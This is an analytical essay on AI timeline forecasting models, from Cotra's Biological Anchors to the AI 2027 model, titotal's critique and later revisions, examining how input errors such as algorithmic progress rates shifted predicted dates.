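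If the errors of the three methods had a correlation of 0.8, the methods together would provide about as much information as 1.15 independent ones. If each method had a typical error of one year, averaging all three would reduce the error to 11 months, compared with about seven months if the methods were independent.

Reasonable inputs to the three-input calculation give dates from 2027 to 2030, and the horizon method allows an even wider range. A forecaster who already expects AC around 2028 can therefore find inputs to each method that give that date, and sincerely consider them plausible.

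As another check, Kokotajlo compared the pace of real events with *AI 2027*. The scenario reaches AC about 1.75 years after its publication in April 2025. If the real world moves at 75% of that pace, AC takes 2.33 years and arrives in August 2027. At 60%, it arrives in early 2028. This method doesn't use the model's equations, but the same group wrote the scenario and graded real events against it.

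More independent checks give less uniform results. Epoch AI's GATE model estimates the computation needed for AGI by comparison with the human brain, and its median inputs give AGI in 2034. Naam finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests, which would also mean later dates. If the horizon on real work is a sixth of that on METR's tasks, reaching a threshold defined by real work takes 2.6 more doublings, or about ten more months at the recent pace. If the gap is widening, as Naam argues, the delay is longer.

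These differences do not refute Kokotajlo's dates, because GATE forecasts a later milestone and Naam's data mostly exclude Anthropic. A fairer test of the methods would be to have several people with different views each choose inputs for only one method, before seeing any results. If their dates still agreed, shared opinions could not easily explain it.

### What the dates assume

All these models assume that AI research will keep getting the inputs it needs. The AI Futures Model assumes that training data improves as fast as algorithms do, although Lifland suspects that a shortage of good data would delay AC a little. Its projections of computing power did not change between December and August, and Halstead expected companies to spend more than the projections assume. Neither model accounts for AI speeding up chip design and production, which would matter mainly after AC.

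The dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The AI Futures Project has stated this assumption since August, and Lifland and colleagues made the same assumption in their November forecast. Zvi notes that companies or governments could act together to slow AI progress, which would lengthen timelines.

A reader who wants the probability that AC will actually arrive has to include her own estimate of the chance of a slowdown. Suppose she accepts Kokotajlo's August forecast of a 50% chance by November 2027, but thinks there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would prevent AC by then. Her probability for that date is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. If the slowdown lasted, her median would be the date by which the model gives AC a 62.5% chance of arriving, because 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%. Two people can agree on every technical input and still forecast different years because they disagree about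 what governments and companies will do.

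## How earlier timeline models have fared

Older timeline models have been public long enough for researchers to measure some of their inputs and find mistakes in their equations, although nobody can check a model's AGI date until that date arrives. The most complete records are for Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* and the April 2025 model behind *AI 2027*.

### Biological Anchors

Cotra forecast when AI would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI and how fast the computation available for training was growing, then calculated when there would be enough. She measured computation as effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computation.

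She did not know how much computation was needed, so she took a weighted average of several biology-based guesses. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, one guess started from the computing capacity of the human brain and another from all the computation in animal brains over evolutionary history. The brain guess came in several versions, depending on whether AI would have to plan over seconds or over years. GPT-3, the most advanced AI system of the time, had taken about 10^23 operations to train, which left a gap of roughly a trillionfold.

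The report's median was around 2050, and by 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to 2040. Both dates now look late to most people who follow the field.

Others before her had forecast AGI by using the brain as a benchmark. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 changed the date to 2040. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project considers this a surprisingly good record compared with what other people were probably saying at the time. But the same basic idea produced dates from 2010 to 2050, and the earliest has already proved wrong, so the method's reputation depends partly on which predictions people remember.

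### The input Cotra had studied least

Cotra's inputs implied that effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew about 10.7-fold a year between 2020 and 2025. Training compute alone grew at the 3.6-fold rate she had expected for the two combined.

According to Astral Codex Ten, she came close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper, but she didn't account for companies also training their models for longer. Her big error was estimating algorithmic progress at about 1.3-fold a year, when it turned out to be about threefold.

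The table shows roughly how much each error matters, starting from a 30-year wait in 2020 and keeping the computation needed for AGI the same. If the growth rate is constant, the wait for AGI is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

| Growth in computing power | Growth from algorithms | Effective compute per year | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | Cotra's assumption | 3.6x | 2050 |
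| Measured | Cotra's assumption | 4.7x | 2045 |
| Cotra's assumption | Measured | 8.3x | 2038 |
| Measured | Measured | 10.7x | 2036 |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone removes 12 of the 14 years. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of her model.

Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a famous system from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years. It had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, at 1.3-fold a year (halving about every 32 months), because researchers can work directly on a narrow test but could not yet measure progress toward a system that nobody had built.

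The adjustment was reasonable but went in the wrong direction. Later research found that the speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, and researchers had already made most of the simple improvements there. The most advanced AI systems had much more room to improve.

Astral Codex Ten took the measured growth rates from a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who took them from the research group Epoch AI. For algorithms, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* states that new training techniques and better data make models three times cheaper to develop each year. This is one organisation's estimate of something hard to measure, and other forecasters use different numbers. In Kwa's model, for example, software efficiency grows fivefold a year. In the rough calculation above, fivefold growth would give a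 median of 2033 and twofold growth would give 2039. Cotra's figure was clearly too low, but uncertainty about the correct one still moves the median by six years.

### What the critics got right and wrong

Many critics attacked Cotra's strange guesses about how much computation AGI needs. Astral Codex Ten replies that these hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest guesses cancelled out. If she had kept only the most plausible guess, which was based on a human brain that plans over hours or days, her dates would barely have changed.

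That defence depends on the guesses cancelling out. A year is about 30 million times as long as a second. If the computation needed grows in proportion to the planning period, switching from a one-second period to a one-year period would have changed Cotra's date by about 13 years at her assumed growth rate, almost as much as her error about growth. Averaging the guesses protected her from this uncertainty, but Astral Codex Ten admits that it is hard to tell whether this was good method or good luck.

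The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's whole model was a complicated way of assuming that Moore's Law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would continue. Chips did keep improving, so that assumption was not the problem. But nostalgebraist also pointed out, almost in passing, that the forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image recognition and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong inputs. The algorithm forecast turned out to be the model's decisive weakness, though nobody measured its full effect until years later.

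Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant, as new ideas had made aeroplanes possible within a few years. No such break has occurred, and AI has mostly improved through more computation and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed. But he was right that AI would probably arrive sooner than 2050. He reasoned that either the existing approach would succeed quickly or people would find a better one before the 2050s. This kind of argument can be right that a forecast is too late without giving a date of its own, which makes it hard to score against a model that gave one.

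Two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research made the most useful technical criticism of it. He expected faster algorithmic progress and thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had discussed which inputs were uncertain and let readers change them, but her distribution gave AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving by today's typical median forecast.

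A full sensitivity analysis varies each input across its plausible range and measures how much the result changes. The evidence Cotra cited on algorithmic progress included halving times from 13 to 36 months, or yearly improvements of 1.9-fold and 1.26-fold. Those values give dates of 2043 and 2051 in the rough calculation, while a tenfold error in the computation needed for AGI would move the date by less than two years. The analysis would therefore have shown that algorithmic progress deserved more of her time.

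A sensitivity analysis would not have revealed the true rate, because threefold growth was outside the range of the forecaster's evidence. To give the early 2030s a reasonable probability, she would have needed a much wider range than the available studies suggested. A sensitivity analysis can show where an error would most affect the forecast, but the forecaster still has to imagine how large the error might be.

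Some critics argued only that such forecasts are too uncertain to take seriously, without objecting to anything specific. Astral Codex Ten points out that an uncertain forecast can be too late as well as too early. People who dismissed the 2050s as speculative often acted as if AGI were further away than that, but the model's largest error had made its date too late.

### Running Davidson's model again

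In 2023, the researcher Tom Davidson published a successor to the *Biological Anchors* model in which AI speeds up its own development. Davidson divided software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much additional effective compute AI would need to go from automating 20% of them to all of them. In the model, research accelerates as AI automates more tasks, so the remaining tasks are automated sooner.

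With Davidson's inputs, the model gave a median of 2043 according to Astral Codex Ten, or 2040 according to the AI Futures Project. When Crox replaced the assumed growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements, the date moved to about 2030. The AI Futures Project describes the result as the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Replacing a few measurable inputs moved an old model's date close to current forecasts, which is encouraging for the method. But the new date can't be tested until AGI arrives, and for now it matches only the opinions of people who had seen the same rapid growth. Crox also could not replace the most uncertain input, the effective compute needed for AGI, because nobody can measure it yet.

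### The April 2025 model behind AI 2027

By 2025, forecasters could start from METR's time horizons instead of the brain. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used them to predict when the first superhuman coder (SC) would arrive. An AI company with an SC could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 AI agents for every human research engineer, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

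Their simpler method extended the trend in METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 15 minutes. They estimated that the horizon doubled every four and a half months. They gave similar probabilities to the doubling time staying constant and to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance to growth slowing.

The two forecasters disagreed widely about the horizon an SC would need. Jurkovic estimated a month and a half of human work. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real projects, but raised this to ten years on METR's tasks because those were easier than real work and METR did not time top experts. The table shows how long the horizon would take to reach each threshold, before any other adjustments.

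| Growth of the time horizon | Jurkovic's threshold, 1.5 months | Lifland's threshold, 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 45 months | 73 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 29 months | 37 months |

Lifland's threshold was 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. This adds 28 months to the wait if the doubling time is constant, but only eight months if each doubling is faster than the last. The early dates therefore depended heavily on the choice of curve. The model then added a few months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted time because AI would speed up research along the way.

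The second method, which the authors preferred, started with a forecast of when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, about as well as the best human on each task. It then added time for each difference between that benchmark and real work, such as larger codebases, vaguer instructions and several projects at once. The authors measured these gaps in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The central estimates add up to about 33 months for Jurkovic, 43 for Lifland and 75 for professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, who used the same method. The FutureSearch forecasters expected AI to take much longer to learn to work without outside feedback, and allowed more time for unforeseen problems.

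| Median date for SC, April 2025 | Jurkovic | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 | 2027 | none |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps method | 2027 | 2028 | 2032 |
| All-things-considered forecast | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 |

FutureSearch and the authors used the same structure and data, but their medians from the preferred method were up to five years apart, which shows how much the answer depended on judgement.

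### titotal's objections

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), by a computational physicist who read the code, is the most thorough criticism. It mainly criticizes the curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite near the end of 2028, regardless of where it started or what horizon a superhuman coder (SC) requires.

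A Reddit user showed how strange this was by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. An AI with a horizon 60 billion times shorter should be very far from an SC, but the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026 and the median moved only to 2035. titotal accepted that a curve can approximate fairly well over a short period even if it later becomes absurd. But the authors had offered little evidence for this curve, and they used exactly 10% in every simulation, although it was one of the inputs that affected the result most.

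titotal then fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. Both matched the 11 data points closely. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other reached a few months. METR's data at the time could not say which kind of acceleration was right, or whether there was any.

Another test was to run the model backward. The formula for AI's effect on research implied that progress in 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. Because the formula was so wrong about the recent past, it is a poor guide to the next few years.

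The write-up was also misleading about what the simulations did. It presented a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the code never used that fit, because each forecaster entered a range of dates by hand. A graph that the team shared as its prediction did not come from the model, and its caption put the reduction at 15% per doubling instead of 10%. titotal at first accused the team of leaving the hand-entered dates out of the write-up, but then found them in a table and apologised.

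### What the authors conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that the graph was unrepresentative, promised to explain the RE-Bench step properly, dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth, and paid titotal $500. They still defended the model as the least bad one available, and argued that leaving out an important effect because nobody has measured it would also be a mistake.

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025 in response to earlier feedback. The new medians were 2029 for the time-horizon method and 2030 for the other method. He also now treated the strength of the acceleration as uncertain. The revised model still gave a 25% to 40% chance of an SC by the end of 2027. Lifland later told AXRP that another critic, Peter Johnson, had found problems before titotal did. Lifland agreed with some of the specific criticisms in titotal's article but thought it was too dismissive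 of this kind of forecasting.

He also described a better way to choose the curve. Before checking what his estimates implied for the model, he wrote down how much harder he thought it was to go from one horizon to another, such as from 100 years to 500. He then fitted the curve to those estimates as closely as possible, with a little weight on matching past data. This makes it harder to choose a number because of the date it produces. The method does not provide the evidence titotal wanted, because nobody has observed AI improving at century-long tasks.

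*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that many of the disagreements are about how closely a model should have to match past data, and that titotal demanded too close a match in places. The demand seems fair for the formula that failed when run backward, because the forecasters' own estimate contradicted it. It is harder to apply to the shape of future growth, because a strict rule would force forecasters to use a simple exponential even if they had good reasons to doubt it.

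One reader of the exchange suggested that when well-informed people with good track records choose functions that match their intuitions, outsiders should treat the result as evidence about those intuitions. Such evidence has some value, but it is much weaker than an extrapolation that would have produced the same date whatever the modelers believed.

### Why the date moved by three to five years

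In December 2025, the authors disclosed a programming error in the old model. They had meant to interpolate the gain from AI (the speed-up minus one), but the code interpolated the whole speed-up. In their example, AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast when the SC arrived. Halfway there, the speed-up should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. The error made the median about nine months too early.

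titotal's backward test had found a symptom of this error. Under the intended formula, the gain shrinks toward zero in the past, so research can never run slower than it would without AI. The faulty code allowed exactly that. A simple check against the past had led an outsider to the right part of the model, even though the critique did not identify the bug.

The AI Futures Model replaced the old one in the same month. With Lifland's central inputs, the old time-horizon method had given an SC in January 2027 if growth was superexponential and in September 2028 if it was exponential. The new model gave December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the larger, five-year difference as follows:

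| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the SC arrives | about 2 years later |
| New estimates for the time horizon and other inputs | about 1 year later |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year later |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | about 1 year later |

Only 0.6 of the five years came from the 80% horizon growing more slowly than the old model had predicted. The largest change came from fixing two mistakes about AI's effect on research. One was the programming error, together with an overoptimistic way of filling in the years before the SC. The other was an assumption that software does not get harder to improve, which the authors said they had not realised they were making. Under that assumption, AI that doubled the speed of research would double the pace of progress forever.

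The repaired model was better reasoned than the faulty model of April 2025, but its date may turn out to be less accurate. In November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027. That milestone comes after an SC in the project's sequence, so he must now expect an SC by then too. If he is right, the April 2025 model's date will have been closer because its errors happened to offset something that both models missed. This is a reason to judge a model by its reasoning as well as its date.

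### Grading the scenario

The AI Futures Project also compares real events with the *AI 2027* scenario itself. A score of 100% means events are happening as fast as in the scenario, and 50% means they are taking twice as long. The first grading, in February 2026, gave the widely quoted score of about 65%.

That figure depends on how the authors combined their results. Averaging the categories of predictions gave 58% to 66%, but the mean of the individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. The authors averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and they did not want one subject to dominate. Their reason is sensible, but the choice changes the implied dates. If the scenario's 21 months from publication to an Automated Coder stretch in proportion, a pace of 58% puts that milestone in April 2028 and a pace of 84% puts it in May 2027.

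By August 2026, the range had risen to 70–90%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also uses a revised list of predictions, which omits old ones about benchmarks and computing power and splits AI's effect on research into separate figures for public and internal models. Some of the increase may therefore come from the new list and not from faster progress.

The lowest score in February was 17%, for how much AI was speeding up research. One of the scenario's authors explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that this was mostly due to a change in the starting point. When the team wrote *AI 2027*, METR had not yet published its trial of software developers, and the team overestimated how much AI was already helping. By late 2025, AI's effect had grown to about the level the team had originally assumed for the start of the year, so it seemed hardly to have moved when measured against the old starting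 point. The team's error was more about the level of AI's effect than its growth.

Companies' revenue was higher than in the scenario, but a survey of how prominent AI was in the public mind showed no increase. The authors called this their biggest predictive error, though they suspected they had chosen a poor measure.

The story's predictions about events were also mixed. It described the automation of coding in early 2026 quite well, and its six-month gap between the best American and Chinese models seemed about right. But in the scenario, China merges its AI projects into one national effort. By August it had not done so, and the leading American companies had not secured their systems as well as the fictional one. A single percentage cannot reflect misses like these, which may matter more to governments than a delay of a few months.

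In November, the team interpreted METR's report as showing an AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Progress was therefore behind the scenario on most of the August measures but ahead of it on the November one. The November measure is the most directly relevant to whether AI research will keep accelerating, but it covers only one company.

The scenario's authors should also have expected a score below 100%. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of them, suggested treating it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". The scenario has an SC in March 2027, 23 months after publication. Jurkovic's median of 2028 implied about 59% of that pace, Lifland's 2030 about 37%, and FutureSearch's 2033 about 23%. The actual figure of 65% was faster than all three. These comparisons assume a steady pace, which the scenario does not have, but they suggest that the fast scenario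 was a better guide to 2025 than its authors' more cautious forecasts.

### When forecasters overrule their models

In April 2025, Lifland's preferred method gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder (SC), but he forecast 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked right. His November forecast now suggests that even December 2028 was too late, and that the adjustment made his forecast worse.

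He similarly moved the December 2025 model's median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032. He again allowed for unknown mistakes, though by less than before because the team had tested the new model more carefully. He also allowed for a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo set every date one year later than the model's output, although he felt intuitively that AI was closer. He also knew of private information that pointed toward earlier dates, and expected to move his forecast earlier within months.

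In August 2026, Brendan Halstead lowered the model's probabilities because he thought they were too confident. He put the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at 60% rather than the model's 70%, and the chance by January 2035 at 80% rather than nearly 90%. By then, Kokotajlo trusted the model enough to move its median by only one month, this time to an earlier date.

Most of these corrections for unknown problems made the dates later. One argument for this is that a model of AI progress is more likely to omit an obstacle that nobody has met yet than a source of progress that researchers are already using. The project's first model fits this argument, since correcting its known errors moved its SC date years later. But the largest known errors in *Biological Anchors* and Davidson's model made their dates later, so adding years as a precaution would have moved those dates even further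 from today's forecasts.

If a forecaster does not know which way a model is wrong, a wider distribution is easier to justify than a later median. Lifland and Kokotajlo both widened theirs in December. Lifland had given an Automated Coder a 90% chance of arriving by 2062 and moved that date to 2085, while Kokotajlo raised the probability of both very early and very late arrivals. Publishing the model's output next to the adjusted forecast also helps, because readers can later check whether the adjustments improve accuracy, although there have been too few adjustments so far to tell.

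### What the models have been useful for

The dates have been the least reliable part of earlier timeline models. The date in *Biological Anchors* now appears to have been about 20 years too late. The *AI 2027* team's successive models put a superhuman coder (SC) in 2027, then around 2030, then at the end of 2031. The team returned to 2027 mainly because of one outside investigation. Anyone who planned around one of these medians would have had to change plans within a year or two.

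The models did better at showing which assumptions deserved attention, although critics often noticed this before the authors did. Because the models were written out, readers could examine and change individual assumptions, which they couldn't do with a forecast kept in someone's head. nostalgebraist could point to the neglected forecast for algorithms because Cotra had written it down separately and described how little work she had put into it. titotal could test the curve because the code was public. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal, describes how its author had looked through the same code and set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because the curve seemed suspicious.

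Written models are also easier to correct. Crox changed a few growth rates in Davidson's model and saw how much they affected its results, without replacing the rest. By contrast, nobody can correct the reasoning behind some of Lifland's early revisions, because he has forgotten it.

If the measured growth rates applied from the start, effective compute in 2022 was already about nine times as large as Cotra's inputs implied, and in 2025 it was about 230 times as large. Comparing each input with new data every year could have exposed the problem within two years, early enough to correct it. Researchers can't check the computation or time horizon that AGI requires this early, because they can confirm it only when an AI system reaches AGI.
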